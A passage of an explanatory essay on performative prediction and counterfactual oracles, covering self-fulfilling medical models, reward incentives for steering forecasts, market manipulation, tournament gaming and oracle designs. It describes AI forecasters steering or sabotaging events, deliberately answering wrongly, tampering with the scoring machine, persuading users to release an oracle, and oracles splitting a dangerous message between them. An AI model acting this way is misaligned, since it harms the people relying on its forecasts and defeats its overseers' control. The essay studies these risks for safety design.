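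Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should sometimes steer, but in this example steering means deciding the outcome. A report of 1 would score as well as a report of 0 and would make the event almost certain. A reader who only wanted the matter settled could accept either outcome, but most readers would prefer one, and the Brier score doesn't depend on which they prefer.

#### Medical models that stay accurate while doing harm

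Doctors often use a predicted outcome to decide who gets a treatment, so a prediction can change what happens to the patient. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show that a model can harm patients while its measured performance stays the same or improves. They mention small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid giving burdensome treatment to patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

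Suppose doctors have always treated everyone in two equally large groups of patients. With treatment, 60% of group A and 30% of group B survive. Without it, only 10% of group B would survive. A hospital introduces a model that correctly predicts survival when everyone is treated. Doctors then start treating only patients with a predicted chance of survival above 50%, so they stop treating group B.

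| | Predicted survival, A and B | Actual survival, A and B | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors use the model | 60%, 30% | 60%, 30% | 0.65 | 0 | 0.225 |
| After doctors use the model | 60%, 30% | 60%, 10% | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.185 |
| After retraining on the new data | 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | 0.77 | 0 | 0.165 |

Overall survival falls from 45% to 35%, but the AUC and Brier score both improve, because the deaths in group B make outcomes easier to predict. A hospital that monitored only these two measures would think the model was a success.

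The calibration error is a sign that something has changed, but retraining removes that sign. The retrained model predicts 10% survival for group B, which is accurate because doctors withhold the treatment. The model has reached a fixed point, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber because the data a model produces there are always consistent with its predictions.

A model's measured performance can also get worse because the model is helping. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one. The model's predictions for them turn out too high, and its AUC falls because their outcomes are now more like those of lower-risk patients. A hospital therefore can't tell from the AUC alone whether a model is helping. It also has to know whom doctors treated before, whom they treat now and whether the predicted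 outcome is good or bad.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it has not changed anyone's treatment or it has changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, although patients may still want to know their chances. Their proofs cover a simple case, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no characteristic.

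The doctors in the example went wrong because they took the 30% prediction for group B, which was for survival with treatment, as a reason not to treat. They needed a forecast of survival for each option, 30% with treatment and 10% without it ("Forecasts of what would follow from each decision").

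## Whether a rewarded forecaster would try to steer events

The previous section describes which report earns the best expected score when readers react to it. Training doesn't always lead a model to that report, so a score can reward steering without producing a forecaster that steers. The result depends on whether the outcomes already existed when the model answered and on how the training algorithm assigns credit for a good score.

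### Three ways to train on outcomes

A model trained only on past questions cannot earn more reward by steering events, because nothing it reports can change what already happened. It learns how often events occur when its forecasts have no influence on them. Its forecasts may turn out wrong once people act on them, but training never rewarded it for making events more predictable.

The developer might then retrain the model on the outcomes that follow its published forecasts. Suppose the newspaper's AI that forecasts bank runs covers many similar banks and starts by reporting 5%. Readers' reactions make the chance of a run 8.5%. After retraining, the AI reports 8.5%, which makes the chance 9.4%, and further rounds bring both numbers to 10%. No other report would then score better on the outcomes that this one produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable,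 and Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper score such a prediction is always a fixed point. If the forecaster's influence is below 1 everywhere, this kind of retraining reaches the same fixed point from any starting forecast.

In the bank example the influence is above 1 near 60%, so the result of retraining depends on the starting report. Retraining leads to 10% from any report below 60%, and to 90% from any report above it, in which case nine in ten banks suffer a run. The AI doesn't choose between these results, whereas an AI that maximised its expected score would. But an early forecast that is far too high could do as much damage as a deliberate attempt to cause runs.

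Reinforcement learning on live, published forecasts is the set-up that can reward steering. An ordinary gradient method calculates how a slightly different report would have scored on the same outcome. Reinforcement learning instead tries different reports and makes the ones that scored well more likely, whatever the reason they scored well. If a high report scored well partly because it made the event more likely, it gets credit for that too. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, would lead to the performatively optimal report. So would Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each possible report and picks the one with the highest estimate.

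The table compares the two kinds of learning in the tariff example when the influence is 0.3. The accurate report is then 0.7, and the best-scoring report is 0.85. Each push is the rate at which the average reward appears to rise as the report rises, where the reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

| Report | Resulting probability | Push if the algorithm treats the outcome as given | Push if the algorithm also credits influence |
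|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | −0.28 | −0.04 |

The first incentive is 2(f(r) − r), which always pushes the report towards accuracy. The second adds f′(r)(2r − 1), the reward for moving the event's probability further from even odds.

#### When several attempts share one outcome

GRPO's usual setup could remove most of this reward, because it compares several attempts at the same question and scores them all on whether the tariffs end. Suppose the model produces reports of 0.7 and 0.85. If the developer publishes 0.85, the probability rises to 0.745, and the expected Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.201 for the 0.85 report and 0.192 for the 0.7 report. If the developer publishes 0.7, the scores are 0.233 and 0.210. The honest report of 0.7 scores better in both cases, because the unpublished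 attempt also benefits from the steering.

Steering events improves the forecaster's score when each report leads to its own outcome. This would happen if the developer trained the model on simulated readers who react separately to every attempt, or judged each forecast against the average score on other questions. A report of 0.85 then scores 0.201, compared with 0.210 for a report of 0.7 (lower is better).

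Even so, the steering report's 0.009-point advantage is small compared with how much chance affects the score on a single question. A learner that tried each report on separate questions would need about 6,000 questions per report for the difference to reach twice its standard error. At an influence of 0.1, it would need more than a million. Live questions also take weeks or months to resolve, so a model is unlikely to discover weak influence by trial and error alone.

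Oesterheld and colleagues study regret, the gap between a forecaster's total score and the total it would have got by reporting the true probabilities of the same events. Under some technical conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if the average forecast error does, so an algorithm that minimises this kind of regret becomes accurate. If the comparison instead accounts for how different reports would have changed the events, only performatively optimal forecasters have no regret. They also show that the price in a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight in the market.

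### Four routes to steering

A developer might avoid training on live forecasts altogether. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which a model could still end up choosing forecasts for their effects:

1. The model searches. It considers several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to work this way.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as competition between companies.
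3. The model generalises badly. It trains only on historical data, and people then use it where it knows that it can influence the outcome.
4. Developers create powerful models by some method that doesn't rely on gradient updates at all.

A model that used search could learn to steer even if the training signal were faint. If it understands importers, it can work out that a high forecast will make them postpone orders, without having tried it thousands of times. Language models that reason before answering could do this in principle. Their reasoning is at least partly visible, so a developer could look for passages that consider how readers will respond. Such passages wouldn't prove steering, because an honest forecaster also has to consider readers' responses to find the fixed point.

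A model trained on past questions might still try to steer events once its forecasts can influence them. On past questions, reporting an event's probability and reporting whatever will score best give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the training can't distinguish between the two policies. However, the second policy needs extra reasoning that the training never rewards, which is a reason to expect the first. The theory doesn't determine which policy a model would learn. Oesterheld and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own results, since a model can pursue a different goal on new questions even if the training set the right incentives.

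Hudson gives the extreme example that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy could score better by causing deaths. Causing deaths would take far more power than its forecasts give it today, but the example shows why accuracy alone is a poor goal for a system that can change what it predicts.

#### Selection among learners

The best-known experiments on this question concern the second route. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces two very simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. A learner fails the test if it gives up accuracy now to make the future easier to predict.

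In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. The learner's objective is to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to make their own future easier got better results, and the selection step copied them.

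Q-learning sometimes failed the second test without any selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then credited the current move with a reward that resulted from the previous one.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its influence. This reduced failures to nearly the normal level in both tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work in a more complex simulation, in which a system recommended news articles to users whose interests shifted towards whatever they saw. Population-based training made that recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more.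 Among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, those from population-based training caused more change than ordinary ones of the same accuracy.

These learners were tiny, and the researchers built an exploitable opportunity into each environment, so the tests are weak evidence of how often real systems would steer. They do show that a harmless training method can become harmful when someone adds a selection step. A company adds such a step when it runs several versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best live scores, although this would select for steering rather than luck only if the forecasters had strong influence over events or made a great many forecasts.

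### The Predict-O-Matic

Much of the informal debate about steering goes back to *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski about a machine built to predict as accurately as possible. Its forecasts move share prices and votes. One character worries that the machine will push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, however horrible. Another points out that a prediction market would reward people for causing surprises, for instance by ruining a company after betting against it. By the end, part of the machine has become an agent that predicts accurately so that the learning algorithm keeps it, but occasionally alters its predictions for other purposes.

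*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes cases in which forecasts affected important events, or may have. In 2014, a projection of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases without further intervention helped trigger the international response that kept the number far lower. Confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 may have reduced turnout among Democrats. James Comey, then FBI director, later acknowledged that he had assumed Clinton would win when he decided to tell Congress about a reopened investigation. No forecaster in these cases chose a number to improve its score.

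One objection to the story is that a predictor need not represent itself as a cause of anything. A learning algorithm that finds patterns in data has no special knowledge of its own role. Its model of the world may include a machine that issues forecasts, but it would treat that machine like any other object. It also can't use its own forecast as an input, because it hasn't made the forecast yet. Simulating itself making the forecast would require a simulation within the simulation, and so on without end. It would have to stop at some point and rely on a rough guess about its output, which doesn't amount to a plan to make the forecast come true.

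This is a good description of a model that learns from a fixed set of past questions, but it is less convincing for one that learns from the results of its own published forecasts. That kind of training can favour forecasts that make themselves come true, even if the model doesn't represent its own influence on events. Krueger's learners exploited their influence in this way.

A predictor may also need only a rough model of itself. Suppose it has learned from past data that "the machine on the desk" tends to issue gloomy forecasts that come true. It can then predict another gloomy forecast and the reaction to it, and so report a high chance of disaster, without simulating itself in detail. Language models start with some knowledge of their role, since they were trained on a great deal of text about AI systems and the prompt often includes who will use the answer.

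A forecaster can do some of this harm without a self-image or a reward for influence. Suppose a machine assumes its forecasts have no influence and predicts either A or B, each as often as it has occurred in the past. When it predicts B, B always happens. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. A therefore happens 1% less often than the machine predicts it, so each time the machine updates on its record, it predicts A a little less often. After 100 updates, a machine that began with equal shares would predict A only 18% of the time. Eventually it would reach a fixed point where it predicts only B and A never happens again.

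#### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models choose forecasts to make them come true. The nearest evidence comes from toy environments like those of Krueger and colleagues. Hudson also trained predictors in a toy environment and found that some learned manipulative behaviour, which a different scoring method could remove ("Forecasts of what would follow from each decision").

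A basic test could describe the tariff example to a model, including the rule for how readers react, and promise to grade its forecast by Brier score. An honest model would report about 0.70 and a steering one about 0.85. The experimenter would also have to ask the same question with the forecast kept secret, to check that a high report wasn't just overconfidence. A model might fail simply because it can't do the algebra, so the test would be most informative for models that can calculate both numbers when asked directly.

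### When the forecaster can act

So far the forecaster could affect the event only through its report. An AI agent that can also send emails, place orders or change software has other ways to make its forecast come true. If it reports a probability of 0.9, its Brier penalty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. When the event wouldn't otherwise happen, the agent can therefore reduce its penalty by 0.80 by making it happen.

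| Report | Gain under the Brier score if the event happens instead of failing | Gain under the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.60 |

For a report below 0.5, the forecaster gains the same amount by preventing the event. Under the Brier score the gain never exceeds 1, while under the log score it grows without limit as reports become more confident. Because the log score penalizes confident mistakes so heavily, it also gives the forecaster a strong incentive to avoid them by interfering.

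A forecaster that plans ahead can do better still by choosing its report and its action together. If it believes that the tariffs will end with probability 0.7, its expected penalty for an honest report is 0.21. If it could fix the outcome for certain, it could report 1 and end the tariffs, or report 0 and keep them in place, and its penalty would be zero either way. It would presumably pick whichever was easier. In the example of a product launch, delaying the launch is likely to be easier.

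McCarthy's weatherman would gain the same 0.21 from research that settled the question, because a proper score gives the same reward for finding out what will happen as for deciding it. Larger stakes therefore encourage both, and a forecaster's choice between them depends on the drawbacks of each. Suppose the drawbacks of research are equivalent to losing 10 points and those of interference to losing 50. Neither is worthwhile at the original stake, but at a thousand times that stake, either would save 210 points. Research is then the better choice, unless it can't give a clear answer, in which case interference is better. At both stakes, 0.7 remains the best report for a forecaster that does neither.

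The size of a training reward for accuracy matters only relative to the other terms in the total reward. If the accuracy score is the whole reward, multiplying it by a thousand doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. If the developer also subtracts a penalty for interfering, raising the reward for accuracy without raising the penalty can make interference worthwhile again. A stake that exists only in the prompt is probably a weaker motive, given how little models responded to promised tips and threatened penalties. But models had no opportunity to interfere in those experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence.

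The easiest event for a model to control is its own behaviour. In the quiz described in the section on training, some scoring rules rewarded a model for answering wrongly on purpose, because it could predict that failure with certainty. The same problem could arise whenever a developer rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour, since the model can make itself easier to predict without understanding itself any better.

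#### Scores that do not reward sabotage

A client who knows which outcome is better can choose a scoring rule that never rewards the forecaster for causing the worse one. Shi and colleagues call such rules principal-aligned, because economists call the client the "principal", and work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

The slope at r of the curve from the first section is how much more a report of r earns if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the client wants the event to happen, the slope must never be negative. The Brier score's curve slopes downwards below 0.5, so an employee who gives a product a 0.3 chance of shipping on time earns 0.40 more if it ships late than if it ships on time. Adding a bonus of 1 point for shipping on time turns the curve into p², which never slopes downwards. The honest report is still best, and the same employee now earns 0.60 more if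 the product ships on time.

The bonus becomes expensive when there are many forecasters. Prediction markets keep costs down by paying each trader only for improving on the previous price. Suppose a company runs such a market with the adjusted score, and a trader moves the price from 0.9 to 0.6. The trader loses 0.15 if the product ships on time and gains 0.45 if it doesn't, so the trader again has a reason for sabotage. The company could prevent this by paying every forecaster the full score, but its costs would then rise with the number of forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any mechanism that never rewards harmful actions costs the client roughly n times as much as one that sometimes does, where n is the number of participants. They get a similar result when the client's preferences are uncertain or the participants can take only certain actions.

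A client who wants the forecaster to have no interest in the outcome cannot achieve this with a strictly proper score, because every such score makes the forecaster prefer one outcome at nearly every report. Removing that preference entirely would require the slope to be zero everywhere, which gives a flat line and corresponds to a fixed fee. The client can instead limit what the forecaster can do, penalise interference directly, or break the link between the reward and the published forecast.

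### Moving a price without moving the event

Manipulating a market price is different from manipulating the event. A trader who pushes up the price of "the tariffs will end" has made the forecast worse but hasn't changed the tariffs. If the trader holds the position until the question resolves, the payout depends on the real outcome, so the distorted price brings no profit by itself. The trader gains from the distortion only by selling at that price, or through an outside interest in what people believe.

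Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long small price distortions last in 817 markets on the prediction market site Manifold. In each market, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5 points, or do nothing. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more activity or a matching market on another website.

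Manifold is a favourable place to look for such effects because most of its markets used a play currency that users could only donate to charity. But Rasooly and Rozzi found broadly similar results in a follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They suggest that the changes lasted because they were small enough to look plausible. In an older experiment with bets on horse races, the effects disappeared within about 20 minutes, although the experimenter cancelled the bets soon after placing them.

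Very large traders can cause bigger changes. In 2024, a French trader bet about $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily raised the market's estimate of Trump's chances. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one rich trader whose estimate was wrong. The price moved in proportion to that trader's share of the money and the size of the error, then recovered. Recovery took longer when the other traders followed the market price or were slow to learn. Public opinion in the simulation drifted at random and never responded to the market, so the simulation can't show whether a distorted price would change the election.

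A false price can affect the event if the people involved believe it. In July 2017, an unknown organisation called Delphi Analytica published a poll, apparently fake, that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Michigan's senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow victory fell from 78 cents to 63, then closed the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and soon said he would take a "hard look" at running. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) discusses the case as a warning about what larger forecasting competitions might attract. The political scientist who investigated the poll thought its creators mainly wanted attention, with profit second.

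For an AI forecaster, the distinction matters most when a developer doesn't want to wait months for outcomes and scores forecasts against a later market price instead. A model that can also trade could then improve its score by moving the price, which is much easier than changing the outcome, for example by ending a tariff.

### What tournaments reward

Forecasting tournaments show how people respond when they aren't rewarded purely for accuracy. Most contestants can't influence the events, but they can influence each other. Contestants who are ranked against each other gain as much from a rival's mistakes as from their own accuracy.

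The mildest way a rewarded forecaster might respond is by withholding information. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on no more than 21% of the questions they forecast, and one of the ten admitted commenting less because sharing wasn't to their advantage. The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes had to require at least three comments from each participant. Contestants could also publish misleading arguments, or open extra accounts that make bad forecasts to make their main account look better. Sempere and Lawsen didn't think misleading information was an urgent problem in 2021, when tournaments were small and participants often knew each other. AI systems can produce arguments and accounts far more cheaply than people can.

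Contestants can also improve their results by choosing which questions to answer. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 does better by skipping every question whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they know the probability exactly, because an honest forecast is expected to worsen their average. These are often the questions on which a client most needs help. If the ranking instead depends on the total lead over other forecasters, contestants benefit from answering every question, even if they only copy the crowd's average. That average always scores at least as well as the typical member of the crowd, so a contestant who knows nothing about the subject can still build up a lead.

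Paying forecasters before the outcome is known can also let them win rewards by coordinating their answers. Replication Markets, a project that forecast whether scientific findings would hold up, paid some of its prizes according to how forecasts compared with other participants' answers. In one round, the organisers discovered that a coordinated group had submitted about a third of the surveys. They judged that this would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though less than they had feared. A developer who rewards AI forecasters for agreeing with each other, because the real outcomes take too long, would create the same opportunity to coordinate.

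Delay can distort even an individual forecast. One of the best forecasters on the platform CSET-Foretell said they gave a high probability that the US government would sue a large technology company because a yes would bring many points soon, while a no could come only years later, when they would probably no longer care about their score. A model could learn the same bias if its developer trained it on questions as soon as they resolved, instead of waiting for each question's deadline, as Turtel and colleagues did for their Polymarket test set.

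## Counterfactual oracles: rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads

A forecaster can gain from steering events with its report only if people see the report and the forecaster's reward then depends on what happens. A developer can prevent this by showing people some forecasts and scoring only the others. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

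An oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Developers might restrict a powerful AI to this role to limit the harm it can do, but it could still influence people through its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would persuade its users to release it, which would give it the maximum reward. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to escape, but an oracle that never gets a reward also has no reason to answer correctly.

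### The erasure event

The design gets round this with a random draw.

1. Someone asks a question whose outcome a program can check later, and the oracle answers.
2. A random draw, which the oracle can't predict or influence, decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of this is small, say 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
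4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. A program stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value of whatever it was asked about, S is a proper score, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the chance of an erasure times the expected score in an erasure, because the other occasions always add zero. In an erasure nobody has seen the answer, so it can't change F. The usual result for proper scores then applies, and the best answer is E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. For a yes-or-no event, this is the event's probability if nobody reads the forecast.

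In the tariff example, where the chance is 0.7 without a forecast, scoring published forecasts made 0.85 the best report. With erasures, the expected penalty for reporting r is

0.01 × [(r − 0.7)² + 0.21],

which is lowest at 0.7. The low chance of an erasure makes research a hundred times less rewarding, but the developer can multiply the score by 100 to make up for this. Under ordinary scoring, a larger stake would also increase the gain from a steering report. Here there is no such gain.

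For numerical questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke use the tangent-line construction described in the first section. With the curve g(o) = o², the reward is F² − (F − o)². The F² term is harmless in an erasure because the answer can't affect it. If people read the answer, though, this term would reward the oracle for making F as large as possible.

### Which link each mode cuts

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) explain the design with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the world, because people act on what they read. Another runs from the world to the reward, because the outcome determines whether the answer was right. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from that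 thing to the reward. The ordinary system has both an incentive and a way to influence the world. For example, it could predict that a company will go bankrupt within a week and so frighten off the investors who keep the company going.

When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, its reward is zero whatever happens in the world. The answer can still change the world, but the oracle gains nothing from this. When the answer is erased before anyone reads it, the reward does depend on what happens. The oracle would then benefit from a more predictable outcome, but it can't bring one about through an answer that nobody reads.

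*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) shows the same idea with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends only on the other copy, where nobody reads it, so the diagram has no path from the actual world to the reward.

The argument applies only to influence through the answer. An agent that can also affect the event directly would still have a reason to make its forecast come true when its answer is erased.

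### The company-profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle. It forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, which earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody reads the forecast. If people do read it, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The table shows the results of several forecasts for the company that would earn 6 if nobody read its forecast.

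| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, so it forecast 6 for this company. When people read that forecast, the company earned 7.8, and more training would not have fixed the error. Every company earns 30% more than its forecast when people read it. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts settles at about 19. That is a typical error of more than 4, on profits that average 12.5 when nobody reads the forecasts.

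Readers who know about the 30% can't correct the forecast just by adding it. If they all acted on a corrected forecast of 7.8, the company would earn 8.88, and if they all acted on a forecast of 8.88, it would earn about 9.5. Repeated corrections converge to the fixed point of 10.5, where the forecast matches what the company earns.

The experiment shows how much accuracy the design loses but doesn't test its benefit. Once the forecast is public, these profits are certain. A forecaster scored on published forecasts would therefore get a perfect score by reporting 10.5 and would gain nothing from an inaccurate report. To test the benefit, an experiment would need uncertain events that a forecaster could make more predictable.

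### When the unread answer is the useful one

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that someone who asks about future risks wants predictions that stop themselves from coming true. In the Covid example of Boeken and colleagues, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above one half. Distancing prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain, so no published forecast can be accurate. A counterfactual oracle reports the chance of an outbreak if nobody sees its forecast, which is 1. When the officials read that forecast, they impose distancing and prevent the outbreak, so the forecast is useful to them even though it turns out wrong.

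6 is the wrong number for an investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer already knows that its premise is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world". How much this matters depends on the forecaster's influence. If one person privately asks about an election abroad, the probability is practically the same whether or not they read the answer.

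Heitzig would rather have the oracle predict what happens after people read its answer. Several answers may then be accurate, as in the bank run, and the oracle's choice between them would decide what happens. Heitzig proposes publishing a range set by a fixed rule, so that the oracle has nothing to choose. Under mild conditions, the range runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

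Suppose instead that a start-up has a 0.4 chance of success without a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that forecast accurate. Corrections that start from 0.4 lead down to 0.1, so under the same conditions the oracle would report a range of 0.1 to 0.4 and leave out 0.8 and 0.9. Another version of the rule includes every fixed point, but the founder would learn very little from a range of 0.1 to 0.9. The oracle also has to predict how people would react to ranges that nobody has published, and only the range it publishes gets tested against an outcome.

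### Erasures as training examples

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms. The oracle keeps learning while it is in use, and the developer picks the training questions at random. An erasure means that the developer has picked that question as a training example. People may look at the question, but nobody may let the oracle's answer affect the outcome it trains on.

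A model that trains only on past questions also can't affect the outcomes, as the previous section explained. Randomly erasing forecasts adds current questions to the training data, so the oracle can adapt as the world changes. These questions come from the same stream as the ones people want answered.

Paul Christiano had earlier described this kind of sampling as "counterfactual oversight", a way to supervise AI systems in general. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an evaluator checks a small random share of a system's decisions, chosen after the system has made them. If the system can't predict which decisions will be checked, it can't behave well only on those, so a system that does well on them must also do well on the rest. Christiano thinks most present systems don't need such strict randomness, but finds it reassuring that a method with fairly little overhead exists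 for much more capable ones.

This guarantee is limited for forecasts because, although the erased answers are a fair sample of the oracle's answers, their outcomes aren't representative of what happens after publication. The company-profit network predicted profits perfectly when its forecasts were erased and wrongly when they were published. Random checks also tend to miss rare events. If an oracle gives one harmful answer in 10,000 and the developer erases 1% of answers, there is a 99% chance that people will read the harmful one.

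#### What erasures cost

At an erasure rate of 1%, a developer would need about 700,000 questions to collect 7,076 for training, the number Turtel and colleagues used in 2026. The developer could erase a larger share of answers, but users would then lose more of them. Training the model on past questions first, and using erasures only to keep it up to date, would require fewer erasures. The developer can also skip the training update whenever people read the answer, because training on a zero reward adds noise and teaches the model nothing.

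Some erasures have much worse consequences than a missing answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can learn from an erasure only if someone tries the treatment without seeing the forecast. If the question is about an epidemic, an erasure may suppress a warning that would have saved lives. The developer can't simply exempt important questions from erasure. An oracle that could recognise those questions would have no incentive to answer them accurately, because its answers to them would never be scored.

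#### When there is more than one oracle

Users whose answer is erased will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle may predict it. The first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast.

In the company example, suppose two oracles serve the same investors, who read one oracle's forecast whenever the other's is erased. When the first oracle's forecast is erased, the company earns 4.2 plus 60% of the second's forecast, and vice versa. If both forecast 6, the company earns 7.8, and both oracles learn to forecast higher. They settle at about 10.5, as they would have if trained on published forecasts, so the erasures achieve nothing. This is harmless here, but if two oracles forecast the bank run and both start above 60%, they could drift up to the 90% forecast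 that causes it.

The same thing could happen without any backup arrangement if several companies ran their own oracles for the stock market. A commenter on Dai's essay suggests that the companies would all have to use the same random draw, so that their oracles' answers were hidden at the same time. Competitors would presumably find it hard to agree on that.

#### Tampering with the score

The design also assumes that the oracle can't interfere with the program that scores it. In the discussion of Dai's essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the oracle might be able to affect the physical machine that computes the score, and might attack it to get reward. Dai replied that the program can be extremely simple. It only has to store a number and measure its distance from an independently established outcome, which leaves much less to attack than a human reader does.

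Dai later became less confident that this was enough. Training might produce a model whose goal is to forecast accurately, or one whose goal is to have a small error recorded. The two behave identically as long as neither has a chance to tamper, so training can't distinguish them. Even the first might try to change the outcome to match its forecast. The developer needs a model that reduces its error as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does, which Dai considers a rather unnatural kind of agent. One reply in the discussion was that gradient descent doesn't push a model towards tampering that never happened in training. That makes tampering less likely, but it is a claim about which goals training tends to produce, and erasures don't show whether it is true.

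The zero reward for read answers also protects people only if the oracle optimizes solely for its reward on the current question. An oracle that optimized for rewards on later questions too could use an answer that people read to gain influence it could use later. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that this risk is greater when developers select among models by their results than under ordinary training.

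### Erasures that happen only in a model

Holtman's version of the oracle shows users every answer. It learns a model of the real world and uses it to build an imaginary one in which people who ask a question always see a blank screen. The oracle then displays, in the real world, the answer that would best predict events in the imaginary one, so it has no incentive to account for how users will react.

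The difficulty moves to the learned model, which has to predict what happens after a blank screen without having seen one. In the company example, a learner that had seen many published forecasts could work out that each extra point of forecast adds 0.6 to the profit. If it treated a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it would predict a profit of 4.2, when the right answer is 6. Holtman notes that the real erasures in the original design solve this problem, because they serve as experiments showing what happens without an answer. A learner might instead use occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about this one as a blank screen would. That could make many erasures unnecessary, provided the learner can tell which answers are unrelated.

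### Oracles with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, always lets people read the answer and always rewards it. It is meant to be safe because it can only choose from a short list of answers, such as yes and no, none of which could plausibly persuade anyone to release it. Because people see the results, they can ask it questions that no program could score. For example, it could pick the most promising research project from a list. The users would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they thought its choice had turned out.

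Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can communicate but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. If the oracle could report the chance of the tariffs ending only in steps of 0.1, reporting either 0.8 or 0.9 would give it a better expected Brier score (0.202) than reporting the accurate 0.7 (0.210, where lower is better). Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

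Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Suppose the developers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, and they ask each of two oracles for half of a 10-bit answer. Each oracle can send only 32 different messages, but together they can produce 1,024 combinations, which nobody has checked. If the users can't verify the first half before they get the second, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message. The same applies to a single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions.

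### Predictors with no stake in outcomes

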